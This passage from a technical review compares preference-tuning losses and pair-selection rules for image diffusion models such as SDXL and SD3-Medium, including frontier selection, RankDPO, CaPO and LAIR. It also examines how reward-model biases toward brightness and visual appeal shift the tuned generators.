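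Frontiers also become less selective with more scorers, because each new scorer gives an image another chance to outscore its rivals. If the scorers were independent, the upper frontier for 16 candidates would contain 3.4 images on average with two scorers, 6.5 with three and 11.9 with five. With Syn-Pic's four candidates and five scorers, it would contain an average of 3.7 images, leaving almost nothing to reject. Real scorers agree more than independent ones would, so their frontiers are smaller, but the rule still suits a few scorers and many candidates better than many scorers and few candidates.

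### How frontier selection compares with a sum

Lee and colleagues tested frontier selection on SDXL and SD3-Medium. Each generator produced 16 images for each of 100,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of user-written Stable Diffusion prompts. The researchers scored the images with MPS, VQAScore and VILA. For comparison, they also added the three calibrated rewards with equal weights and paired the images with the highest and lowest totals.

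The team trained each generator with three losses: Diffusion-DPO, IPO (whose target gap is the same for every pair) and CaPO's loss (whose target is the gap in calibrated reward). The table gives average scores on PartiPrompts for SDXL and on DPG-Bench for SD3-Medium. Before tuning, SD3-Medium scored 13.39 on MPS, 0.908 on VQAScore and 5.793 on VILA.

| Generator and loss | MPS, sum | MPS, frontier | VQAScore, sum | VQAScore, frontier | VILA, sum | VILA, frontier |
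|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | 11.48 | 11.54 | 0.829 | 0.834 | 6.193 | 6.294 |
| SDXL, IPO | 11.49 | 11.52 | 0.828 | 0.830 | 6.111 | 6.238 |
| SDXL, CaPO | 11.62 | 11.66 | 0.834 | 0.839 | 6.258 | 6.340 |
| SD3-Medium, Diffusion-DPO | 13.50 | 13.55 | 0.910 | 0.909 | 5.832 | 5.922 |
| SD3-Medium, IPO | 13.47 | 13.55 | 0.912 | 0.913 | 5.847 | 5.913 |
| SD3-Medium, CaPO | 13.56 | 13.58 | 0.912 | 0.914 | 5.833 | 5.943 |

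Frontier selection scored higher in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The exception was VQAScore for SD3-Medium with Diffusion-DPO. Most differences were small, and the clearest were on VILA. SDXL trained with the CaPO loss beat the original SDXL on VILA 79.2% of the time with frontier pairs and 75.0% with summed scores. On MPS, it won 61.2% of the time with either method.

The consistency is good evidence that frontier selection raises these scores, but the reason is less clear. The sum rule gives one fixed pair per prompt, while the frontier rule can draw a different pair each time. SDXL trained for up to 10,000 steps on batches of 256 pairs, or about 26 pairs per prompt, and under the sum rule those would all have been the same two images. Some of the benefit may come from more varied pairs, which a team could also get by pairing the top few images by total score with the bottom few. The test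 also didn't include a sum with tuned weights.

Lee and colleagues also tuned a generator for each of the three scorers, in separate training runs, and merged the generators' weights. With Diffusion-DPO and IPO, merging did about as well as frontier selection. With the CaPO loss, frontier selection was better on all three scorers for SDXL, but merging was slightly better on MPS for SD3-Medium.

The team used the same three scorers to choose the pairs and evaluate the results, and didn't ask people to compare frontier selection with selection by summed scores. Five raters per prompt judged the complete method, which combines frontier pairs with the CaPO loss, on 200 prompts. They preferred the tuned SDXL to the original 54.5% of the time and the tuned SD3-Medium to the original 53.5% of the time. Against an SDXL trained with Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic's human labels, the CaPO version won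 52.0% of the time, a margin too small to distinguish from chance with 1,000 votes.

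## Training on pairs, ranked lists and score differences

In Diffusion-DPO, the label for each preference pair records only which image won, though a reward model's scores also give the margin. Scores of 20.01 and 20.00 produce the same label as scores of 23 and 20. People's votes on the near-tie would split, but a reward model scores the same image higher every time.

### Labels with no stopping point

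Let $m$ again be the input to the sigmoid in the Diffusion-DPO loss. It is the margin by which training has moved the generator towards the preferred image and away from the rejected one. Suppose a pair appears many times, and a share $p$ of its labels favor the same image. The average loss is

$$-p\log \operatorname{sigmoid}(m) - (1-p)\log \operatorname{sigmoid}(-m)$$

and its slope is $\operatorname{sigmoid}(m) - p$. The loss is therefore lowest where $\operatorname{sigmoid}(m) = p$, which means $m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

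| Share of labels favoring the image | Best margin $m$ | Difference in denoising error at a beta of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.0004 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.0011 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.0023 |
| 100% | No finite value | No finite value |

When votes split 70 to 30, the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.85. A scorer's labels put every pair in the last row, where the slope of the loss is $\operatorname{sigmoid}(m) - 1$. This is negative at any finite margin, so widening the margin always lowers the loss. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) makes this argument for language models and concludes that the model overfits however strong the penalty for leaving the reference model is. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also warns that DPO can end up with too little regularisation.

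In practice the margin stays finite because the loss flattens as the margin grows, and training eventually stops. The magnitude of the slope is 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.047 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. With a larger beta, the generator can reach a given margin by changing less, but at any beta, increasing the margin still lowers the loss.

Relabelling removes a lot of noise by discarding the minority votes, but it has a less obvious drawback, because on contested pairs those votes also kept the margin small.

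A wider margin between the preferred and rejected images does not guarantee better pictures. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion-SDPO* that Diffusion-DPO can raise the denoising error on both images in a pair. The model can become so much worse at denoising the rejected image that it also becomes worse at denoising the preferred one, even as the margin grows. To prevent this, they scale the gradient from the rejected image according to how well it aligns with the gradient from the preferred one.

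A team can also keep the Diffusion-DPO loss and replace the all-or-nothing label with the scorer's estimate of $p$. For a Bradley-Terry scorer, $p$ is the sigmoid of the score gap, so the best margin is the score gap. Lu and colleagues used graded PickScore labels, which follow the same idea.

### RankDPO

Karthik and colleagues keep the winner-takes-all labels but give some pairs more weight than others. Their loss, RankDPO, trains on all four Syn-Pic images for a prompt at once. It starts by measuring how much worse the generator has become than the reference model at denoising each image $i$:

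$$s_i = e_\theta^i - e_{\text{ref}}^i$$

A negative $s_i$ means the generator has improved on that image. When image $i$ beats image $j$, the Diffusion-DPO margin is $m = -\beta(s_i - s_j)$.

The weights come from discounted cumulative gain, a standard way to grade search engines. Each result contributes a gain for its relevance, divided by a discount that grows further down the page, so mistakes near the top cost the most. RankDPO computes the gain from the image's win share $\phi_i$ and the discount from its rank $\tau_i$, where the best image has rank 1:

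$$G_i = 2^{\phi_i} - 1, \qquad D_i = \log(1 + \tau_i)$$

The weight of a pair is the amount by which the total would change if the two images swapped places:

$$\Delta_{ij} = |G_i - G_j| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{D_i} - \frac{1}{D_j}\right|$$

The full loss adds up the weighted Diffusion-DPO losses over every pair in which $i$ ranks above $j$:

$$L_{\text{RankDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \succ j} \Delta_{ij} \log \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(-\beta(s_i - s_j)\big)\Big]$$

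The $i > j$ under the sum in the published formula is best read as saying that image $i$ is preferred to image $j$, not that it has the larger rank number.

Suppose the four images for a prompt have win shares of 13/15, 9/15, 6/15 and 2/15. Their gains are 0.823, 0.516, 0.320 and 0.097, and their discounts, using natural logarithms, are 0.693, 1.099, 1.386 and 1.609. For the first and fourth images, the gains differ by 0.727 and the inverse discounts by 0.821. Multiplying these differences gives the pair a weight of 0.597.

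| Pair | Gap in win share | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st over 4th | 11/15 | 0.597 | 46% |
| 1st over 3rd | 7/15 | 0.364 | 28% |
| 1st over 2nd | 4/15 | 0.164 | 13% |
| 2nd over 4th | 7/15 | 0.121 | 9% |
| 2nd over 3rd | 3/15 | 0.037 | 3% |
| 3rd over 4th | 4/15 | 0.022 | 2% |

The first-fourth pair counts 16 times as much as the second-third pair, whereas plain DPO on all six pairs would count them equally. Because of the discount, the first-second pair has seven times the weight of the third-fourth pair, even though the gap in win share is the same. Two images with the same win share get a weight of zero, so training ignores ties without a special rule.

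The weights depend only on the stored ranking, so they stay the same throughout training. RankDPO recovers some of the information that a plain label discards, but its loss still has no stopping point, because each term is a Diffusion-DPO loss that keeps falling as the margin widens.

### RankDPO's results and the part played by the data

Karthik and colleagues tuned SDXL and SD3-Medium with RankDPO for 400 steps, then tested the tuned models on DPG-Bench and on two benchmarks with shorter prompts, GenEval and T2I-CompBench. GenEval mostly uses an object detector to check for the requested objects, counts and positions. T2I-CompBench uses a question-answering model to check whether each object has the right color, shape or texture.

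| Test | SDXL | SDXL, tuned | SD3-Medium | SD3-Medium, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GenEval, two objects | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| GenEval, counting | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| GenEval, position | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| T2I-CompBench, color | 58.79 | 72.33 | 81.31 | 83.26 |
| T2I-CompBench, texture | 52.99 | 69.67 | 75.91 | 78.72 |
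| DPG-Bench, DSG | 74.65 | 79.26 | 85.54 | 86.78 |
| DPG-Bench, Q-Align | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The gains in counting are reassuring, because none of the five scorers that produced the labels is an object detector. SDXL still puts objects in the wrong place about as often as before. SD3-Medium improved less on most of these tests, but it had already been trained with DPO on three million human preferences. It also follows prompts better than SDXL, so it had less to learn from the other generators' images.

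In a user study on 450 DPG-Bench prompts, people judged images overall, considering both looks and fit to the prompt. They preferred SDXL tuned with RankDPO to the original SDXL and to SDXL tuned with Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic. The two tuned models differ in their training images, labels and loss, so comparing them can't separate the effects of each.

A more useful experiment kept Syn-Pic fixed and changed the training objective. Supervised fine-tuning trains SDXL to imitate the winning image from each pair. The weighted version trains it to imitate all the images, with each weighted by its HPSv2.1 score. Gain-weighted DPO uses RankDPO's gains without its rank discount.

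| Training objective | Q-Align | DSG | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned SDXL) | 0.72 | 74.65 | 84.33 |
| Imitating the winners | 0.78 | 76.56 | 85.45 |
| Imitating all images, weighted by score | 0.79 | 77.02 | 85.55 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.81 | 78.84 | 86.27 |
| Diffusion-DPO with gain weights | 0.82 | 79.15 | 87.43 |
| RankDPO | 0.81 | 79.26 | 87.52 |

Training the model to imitate the winning images gave 41% of RankDPO's improvement in DSG, and plain Diffusion-DPO gave 91%. RankDPO scored 0.42 points higher than Diffusion-DPO. Random labels had changed the same score by a full point, so a difference that small could easily be chance.

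The VQAScore result is more convincing because RankDPO beat Diffusion-DPO by 1.25 points, while random labels had changed that score by only 0.09. Nearly all of the improvement came from the gain weights, and the discount for rank added 0.09. However, VQAScore was one of the five scorers that ranked the images, so a loss that follows the ranking more closely should do well on it.

The same experiments allow a rough comparison between the effect of the data and the effect of the loss.

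| Change | DSG | VQAScore | Q-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic v2 to Syn-Pic, both with Diffusion-DPO | +2.10 | +0.60 | +0.07 |
| Diffusion-DPO to RankDPO, both on Syn-Pic | +0.42 | +1.25 | 0.00 |

The new dataset accounts for all of the gain in visual quality and most of the gain in DSG. The loss seems to matter more than the dataset only for VQAScore. A team that already has a good ranked dataset loses little by training on it with plain Diffusion-DPO.

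### CaPO: matching the score gap

The CaPO loss of Lee and colleagues does have a stopping point. It starts from the same link between rewards and probabilities as DPO, which gives the reward gap within a pair as

$$r(c, x^w) - r(c, x^l) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x^w \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p^*(x^l \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l \mid c)}$$

DPO was designed for data in which the left side is unknown and only the winner is recorded, so it has to go through the Bradley-Terry model. With a scorer, the left side is a known number. Training can then adjust the generator until the right side equals it. Replacing the probabilities with denoising errors, as in Diffusion-DPO, turns the right side into the margin $m$. Lee and colleagues use the calibrated reward $R_{\text{ca}}$ on the left and penalise the squared difference:

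$$L_{\text{CaPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R_{\text{ca}}(x^w, c) - R_{\text{ca}}(x^l, c) - m\big)^2\Big]$$

With several scorers, $R_{\text{ca}}$ is the average of an image's calibrated rewards. It always lies between 0 and 1, so a single extreme score can't produce a very large target, as it could if the loss used raw scores.

IPO (identity preference optimization), which Azar and colleagues proposed for language models in 2023, has the same squared form but a fixed target of 1. In the four-image example from the previous section, the calibrated rewards were 0.614 for A, 0.627 for B and 0.145 for D. The table gives the margin that minimizes each loss for two possible pairs.

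| Loss | Formula | B over D | B over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | $-\log \operatorname{sigmoid}(m)$ | No finite value | No finite value |
| IPO | $(1 - m)^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| CaPO | $(\Delta R_{\text{ca}} - m)^2$ | 0.482 | 0.013 |

IPO limits the margin but sets the same target for a near-tie as for a clear win, while CaPO sets a target close to zero for a near-tie. Both squared losses reduce the margin if it exceeds its target, which the Diffusion-DPO loss never does.

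In these losses, beta also sets the target for the difference in denoising error, which is the target margin divided by beta. At a beta of 500, the target for B over D is 0.00096. The same beta has different effects in the three losses, so Lee and colleagues tuned it separately for each. For SDXL they tried 300 to 1,000 for CaPO, 500 to 2,000 for IPO and 2,000 to 4,000 for Diffusion-DPO.

Even so, CaPO and IPO limit only the difference between the two images' errors, so both errors can rise together without changing either loss. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) similarly objects that, in language models, IPO controls the ratio between two answers' probabilities but doesn't keep each probability near its original value.

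### How CaPO compares with DPO and IPO

Lee and colleagues first trained SDXL with one scorer at a time, pairing the best and worst of 16 images. The table shows how often the tuned generator beat the original on PartiPrompts, according to the scorer in the second column.

| Scorer used for labels | Scorer used for testing | Diffusion-DPO | IPO | CaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPS | MPS | 58.5% | 56.8% | 61.1% |
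| VQAScore | VQAScore | 50.6% | 51.9% | 53.2% |
| VILA | VILA | 81.8% | 76.1% | 83.1% |
| MPS | VQAScore | 49.3% | 50.1% | 49.7% |
| VILA | VQAScore | 46.4% | 48.5% | 49.6% |

CaPO did best on the scorer used for training in all three cases. Training on VILA's labels makes images fit the prompt less well, and the last row shows how far each loss limited this harm. IPO reduced prompt fit less than Diffusion-DPO did, but it also gained less on VILA. CaPO gained the most on VILA and reduced prompt fit the least, as one would hope from a loss that stops widening the gap between two images once it matches the scorer's estimate.

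The team picked the final version of each generator by its win rate on part of PartiPrompts, which also supplied SDXL's test prompts. This may have inflated all the win rates, but the team used the same selection method for all three losses.

CaPO's lead over the other losses was smaller with three scorers and frontier pairs. On the same pairs, Diffusion-DPO gave SDXL about two thirds of CaPO's improvement in MPS score, three fifths in VQAScore and nearly nine tenths in VILA score. On GenEval, CaPO raised SDXL from 0.55 to 0.59 and SD3-Medium from 0.68 to 0.71. These gains are slightly smaller than RankDPO's, but CaPO trained each generator only on its own images, while RankDPO used images from four generators. The two teams also measured different starting scores for SD3-Medium, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between the methods means little.

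The weighting of time steps mattered more than the choice between DPO and CaPO. Lee and colleagues gave noisier steps more weight in all three losses, which amounts to using a different beta at each step. The table shows the win rates of SDXL trained on frontier pairs against the original SDXL.

| Loss | Weighting of time steps | MPS | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaPO | Equal | 56.5% | 70.8% |
| Diffusion-DPO | More weight on noisy steps | 58.1% | 78.6% |
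| CaPO | More weight on noisy steps | 61.2% | 79.2% |

With equal weighting, CaPO did worse than Diffusion-DPO with the better weighting. If a paper introduces a new loss and a new weighting together and compares the result with someone else's released generator, it could easily credit the loss with an improvement that came from the weighting.

Lee and colleagues also tested the effect of the loss separately from that of the data. They generated 16 SDXL images for each Pick-a-Pic prompt and labelled the best and worst with PickScore. They then compared training on these pairs with Diffusion-DPO training on Pick-a-Pic's human labels.

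| Training of SDXL | PickScore | MPS | VQAScore | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels, Diffusion-DPO | 22.71 | 11.59 | 0.834 | 6.049 |
| PickScore labels, Diffusion-DPO | 22.74 | 11.59 | 0.825 | 6.074 |
| PickScore labels, CaPO | 22.83 | 11.71 | 0.838 | 6.141 |

Here the new data alone made almost no difference. The first two rows are nearly equal on three scorers, and the synthetic pairs did worse on VQAScore, leaving SDXL at about its starting score. Changing the loss improved all four scores. This is the reverse of the Syn-Pic result, probably because the images came from different sources. Syn-Pic added better-looking images from other generators, which SDXL could benefit from under any reasonable loss. When all the images come from SDXL itself, it has less to gain from imitating them, and the way the loss uses the scores matters more.

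### Ranked lists

RankDPO splits a ranked list into pairs. The Plackett-Luce model treats the list as a whole, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the original paper on DPO, already included a version of the loss for it. The model assumes that a person picks the best image from the full list, then the best of those left, and so on. With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$ in ranked order, the probability of the whole ranking is

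$$P = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp(r_k)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp(r_j)}$$

*Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diffusion-LPO, which trains the generator to favor each image over all those ranked below it. With two images, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Bai and colleagues report that Diffusion-LPO beats pairwise DPO methods on visual quality and preference alignment. However, it still uses only the order of the images, so if a scorer always returns the same order, nothing limits the gaps between the images' implicit rewards, just as in pairwise training.

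Diffusion LAIR, which Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, introduced, uses the scores themselves and gives every image its own target. It first turns the scores $r_i$ of a prompt's $N$ images into weights that add up to zero:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(r_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/\tau)} - \frac{1}{N}$$

Here $\tau$ is a temperature, and a low one puts nearly all the positive weight on the top image. In terms of the error change $s_i$ used for RankDPO, and with constant factors left out, the loss is

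$$L_{\text{LAIR}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i s_i + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i s_i^2\Big]$$

Setting the slope to zero gives a best value of $s_i = -\frac{N w_i}{2\lambda}$. Each image's error should therefore differ from its value under the reference model by a fixed amount, lower for images with above-average weight and higher for the rest. Unlike the losses based on differences, the squared term also penalises a rise in all the errors at once.

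The table shows how strongly each method pushes each of four ranked images up or down at the start of training, when all the $s_i$ are zero. The upward pushes are scaled to total 1. The RankDPO row uses the win shares from the earlier example.

| Method | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, best against worst | +1.00 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Diffusion-DPO, all six pairs | +0.75 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
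| Plackett-Luce | +0.64 | +0.36 | −0.07 | −0.93 |
| RankDPO | +1.00 | −0.01 | −0.34 | −0.66 |
| LAIR, very low temperature | +1.00 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

Plackett-Luce penalizes the worst image most. RankDPO acts mainly on the best image and has little effect on the second-best, even though the second-best won 9 of its 15 comparisons.

Wang and colleagues tested which parts of the scores matter. They grouped the Pick-a-Pic v2 images by prompt into lists of 2 to 30, scored them with PickScore and trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on them. One version of LAIR used only the ranks, spaced equally, and another used only which image scored highest. They wrote their own RankDPO code because no official version was available. The evaluation scores are averages over PartiPrompts.

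| Training of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.24 | 0.17 |
| RankDPO, reimplemented | 21.64 | 0.40 |
| LAIR, ranks only | 21.73 | 0.58 |
| LAIR, top image only | 21.94 | 0.78 |
| LAIR, full scores | 21.99 | 0.81 |

Knowing only which image was best gave about 95% of the improvement in ImageReward. Adding the full order without the scores made the results worse, probably because equally spaced ranks don't reflect the actual differences in score. At the temperature the team used, each image in a list of 30 gets about half the weight of the one above it, whether the two are nearly tied or far apart. In a list with only one good image, training therefore strongly favors the runner-up even though its score is low.

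List length had little effect on LAIR's results. On a sample of 100 prompts, its ImageReward score was 0.72 with pairs, 0.79 with lists of up to 16 images and 0.75 with lists of up to 30. Most of LAIR's advantage must therefore come from something other than longer lists, such as its use of score gaps, its per-image targets or its training settings.

Random errors in the scores did limited harm, even though the loss relies on exact values. When the team added noise with a standard deviation of one PickScore point, more than the whole improvement from training, ImageReward fell only from 0.81 to 0.70. This test doesn't cover consistent biases in the scorer. Results were more sensitive to the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$. Making it five times smaller cut ImageReward to 0.57, and making it five times larger cut it to 0.53. With a finite target, researchers have to choose where to set the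 target instead of when to stop training.

### Human labels with a different loss

LAIR raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's GenEval score from 42.4 to 51.4. The released Diffusion-DPO version scored 43.3, but it was trained on human labels, so LAIR's lead over it could come from PickScore's labels or from the loss.

Poly-DPO, the loss that Li and colleagues developed alongside ViPO, helps separate the two because they also trained with it on Pick-a-Pic v2, using the human labels. If $p$ is again the probability that the generator implicitly assigns to the labelled preference, Diffusion-DPO scales a pair's gradient by $1 - p$, and Poly-DPO scales it by $(1-p)(1 + \alpha p)$.

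| Generator's agreement with the label, $p$ | Push, Diffusion-DPO | Push, Poly-DPO with $\alpha = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

Diffusion-DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that the generator ranks most strongly against the label, which include many of the mislabeled pairs. Poly-DPO gives these pairs less weight than the uncertain ones.

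Poly-DPO used human labels and no scorer, and raised Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 42.3 to 49.9 on GenEval, most of the way to LAIR's result. A better loss can apparently get much of the same benefit from the original human labels. Both teams compared their methods with a released Diffusion-DPO generator instead of retraining it under their own settings, so some of the difference may come from the settings. The choice of loss mattered much less on SDXL, where Poly-DPO scored 60.3 against 58.0 for Diffusion-DPO, and LAIR scored 59.2 against 57.2.

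## How scorers' tastes in light, colour and style reach the generator

When the loss fits the labels closely, the generator also learns the scorer's biases. If a scorer rates bright pictures higher than people do, bright pictures win more pairs than they would if people had labelled them, and the tuned generator makes more bright pictures. The objective behind DPO can be used to estimate roughly how many more.

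### How a bonus for one trait changes the odds

The best solution to that objective gives each image the reference model's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled. Suppose the scorer adds a bonus $b$ to every bright image. The reward is then $q + b$ for bright images and $q$ for the others, where $q$ covers everything else the scorer responds to. Dividing the total probability of the bright images by that of the others gives the odds of a bright image. The rescaling term cancels, which leaves

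$$\frac{P^*(\text{bright})}{P^*(\text{other})} = e^{b/\beta} \cdot \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{bright})}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{other})} \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{q/\beta} \mid \text{bright}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{q/\beta} \mid \text{other}]}$$

The last fraction equals 1 if brightness is otherwise unrelated to the reward, meaning that $q$ has the same distribution in bright images as in the rest. Tuning then multiplies the odds of a bright image by $\exp(b/\beta)$. If 30% of the reference model's images are bright, the odds are 0.43. With $b/\beta = 1$, tuning raises the odds to 1.16, so 54% of the images are bright.

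| Share of images with the trait before tuning | $b/\beta = 1$ | $b/\beta = 2$ | $b/\beta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 28% | 51% |
| 30% | 54% | 76% | 90% |
| 60% | 80% | 92% | 97% |

The assumption often fails. If bright images also tend to be sharper, and the scorer rewards sharpness, the last fraction exceeds 1 and bright images become more common even if the scorer gives no bonus for brightness itself.

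The formula gives the direction of a change more reliably than its size. Its beta is the constant in the original objective, whereas the values of 2,000 to 5,000 used with Diffusion-DPO include the number of time steps as a factor. Dividing a score by 2,000 would therefore greatly understate the effect. A scorer's all-or-nothing labels also set no finite target for the margin, so the implied bonus can keep growing during training.

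Averaging several scorers' rewards also averages their bonuses. If one scorer gives bright images +1 and another gives them −1, the average is zero and the odds don't change. If both give +1 to images with people in them, the average is still +1, so adding the second scorer doesn't reduce the bonus. Averaging ranks should have a similar effect, though the bonuses no longer average exactly.

Opposite biases cancel fully only if they are equally strong and apply to the same prompts. If one scorer favors bright landscapes and another favors dim portraits, an ensemble could pass on both biases. In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection about gradient methods. They argue that when some developers offset HPSv2.1's bias toward oversaturated images with CLIPScore's bias toward underexposed ones,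 they reach a compromise without removing either bias.

### Brightness, composition and color in tuned generators

*Follow-Your-Preference++* provides the most direct evidence from scorer-built pairs, because it changed the scorer while keeping the inpainting generators and their candidate images the same. Generators tuned on HPSv2's labels produced bright, detailed and vivid pictures, while those tuned on PickScore's labels produced dim, simple and muted ones. GPT-4 then scored the tuned generators' BrushBench images on each quality.

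| Generator | Source of the labels | Brightness | Composition | Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | Ensemble | 78.2 | 80.9 | 78.5 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | Ensemble | 76.4 | 74.1 | 70.5 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

With BrushNet, the gap between HPSv2 and PickScore is 5.7 points for brightness, 8.0 for composition and 10.6 for color. With FLUX.1 Fill, the gaps are only 0.5 to 1.2 points. Perhaps FLUX.1 Fill's candidates for a prompt differed less in these qualities, which would leave fewer chances to pair a vivid image with a muted one. Training may also have changed this generator less overall.

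The team repeated the test with the vision-language model Qwen3-VL as the judge. The three label sources ranked in the same order on every quality for both generators. However, the gaps shrank to between 1.2 and 3.0 points for BrushNet and to less than half a point for FLUX.1 Fill, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

FLUX.1 Fill makes plainer images than BrushNet, and training on HPSv2's labels made them more pleasing. The same labels made BrushNet's images, which were already vibrant, too bright, too intricate and unnaturally vivid. This fits the formula, which multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever the generator starts, so training keeps pushing towards vivid colour even when a generator's images are already as vivid as people want.

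The ensemble's results fall between PickScore's and HPSv2's, but not always midway. With BrushNet, its scores are about three quarters of the way from PickScore's to HPSv2's. Several of the other seven scorers probably share some of HPSv2's preferences.

To find where the scorers' tastes came from, the team had GPT-4 score 1,000 pairs from each scorer's training data. The table shows how much higher the preferred images scored than the rejected ones.

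| Training data | Brightness | Composition | Color |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 (for HPSv2) | +1.4 | +3.6 | +4.1 |
| Pick-a-Pic (for PickScore) | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

HPSv2 therefore seems to have learned its taste from its annotators, who preferred richer and more colorful images. This explanation works less well for PickScore, which favors dim and muted pictures even though Pick-a-Pic's users showed almost no preference either way.

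The comparison of tuned generators doesn't settle this, because it has no scores for the untuned ones, but HPSv2's scores give a hint. Training BrushNet on PickScore's labels lowered its average HPSv2 score on BrushBench from 27.51 to 27.32, so PickScore did move it away from the kind of image HPSv2 scores highly. Training FLUX.1 Fill on the same labels slightly raised its HPSv2 score, from 27.48 to 27.53. PickScore may favor moderate color and detail, less than BrushNet usually produces but no less than FLUX.1 Fill does.

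Both generators fill in part of an existing picture and have to match what surrounds it, so the same labels might cause a larger shift in a generator that produces whole images.

### When looks outweigh the prompt

A scorer's bias toward attractive images does more harm when the user has asked for something else. In an example from *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (Lim and Gandelsman, 2026), the prompt was for a White House hallway with a "black and white film aesthetic", but HPSv3 gave a color image 10.95 and a black-and-white one 9.28. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap would mean an 84% chance that people prefer the color image. In a preference dataset, HPSv3 would mark the color image as preferred, and training on that pair would teach the generator to ignore part of the prompt.

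Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the same pattern in larger tests. They took 300 ordinary image captions and used a language model to rewrite each one to request two to four qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting, clashing colors or a gloomy mood. Generators made one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. The scorers received both images with the rewritten prompt. A large vision-language model picked the image that fit this prompt better, and its choices agreed closely with people's.

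| Scorer | Chose the better-fitting image |
|---|---|
| BLIP-L | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP, which learned to match images with text and had no preference training, did best, while HPSv3 did worse than random guessing. The prompts were therefore not too hard for models of this kind, and preference training is the likely cause of the errors.

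HPSv3 is also among the most accurate scorers on ordinary pairs. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that it agreed with people 74.8% of the time on average across four test sets, compared with 69.5% for PickScore. The two results are compatible because HPSv3 gives appeal more weight than fit to the prompt. Guo and colleagues add that when its developers discarded pairs on which raters disagreed, they also discarded unusual tastes.

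In a second test, Guo and colleagues generated images that expressed happiness, edited only the emotion to make it anger, fear or sadness, and had the scorers compare both versions against a prompt for the negative emotion. HPSv3 scored the matching image higher 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. The corresponding figures were 70%, 64% and 88% for HPSv2, and 96%, 79% and 95% for BLIP.

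The pattern extends to real photographs. The team collected 2,928 pictures with deliberate-looking blur, grain or odd exposure from a photography site, then generated a clean version of each from a description that omitted the style. Even when the scoring prompt asked for the style, HPSv3 rated the clean version 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale that runs from roughly 0 to 15. The gap was 13.2 points for pictures that imitate worn or damaged film.

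About 10,000 abstract and representational paintings averaged 5.86 on HPSv3, which would place them tenth of twelve on its leaderboard of image generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while polished AI images typically reach 10 to 15. This comparison is weaker than the one with photographs because the paintings and the leaderboard images have different prompts, and scores aren't strictly comparable across prompts.

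One image in each of these test pairs was generated from a different prompt, which makes the conflict between appearance and prompt adherence unusually sharp. In a preference dataset, all the candidates come from the same prompt, and often they all follow it or all fail. The scorer's taste does the most harm when only some of them follow it, because those pairs could have trained the generator to follow prompts.

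### Evidence from training with the scorer in the loop

Much of the other evidence comes from reinforcement learning and gradient methods, in which the scorer rates new images throughout training. It shows what a scorer rewards when training can change the generator in any way that raises scores, so it is only indirect evidence about fixed pairs.

Shen and colleagues report that generators tuned this way drift towards reddish tones with HPSv2, purple images with PickScore and overexposure with ImageReward. They also measured how such training affected FLUX.1-dev, using HPSv2.1 as the reward each time. ReFL is the gradient method from the ImageReward paper, and DanceGRPO is a reinforcement learning method. Five annotators rated the images for each of 500 prompts, and the last two columns of the table give the share of "excellent" ratings.

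| Training of FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | Excellent realism | Excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 0.678 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
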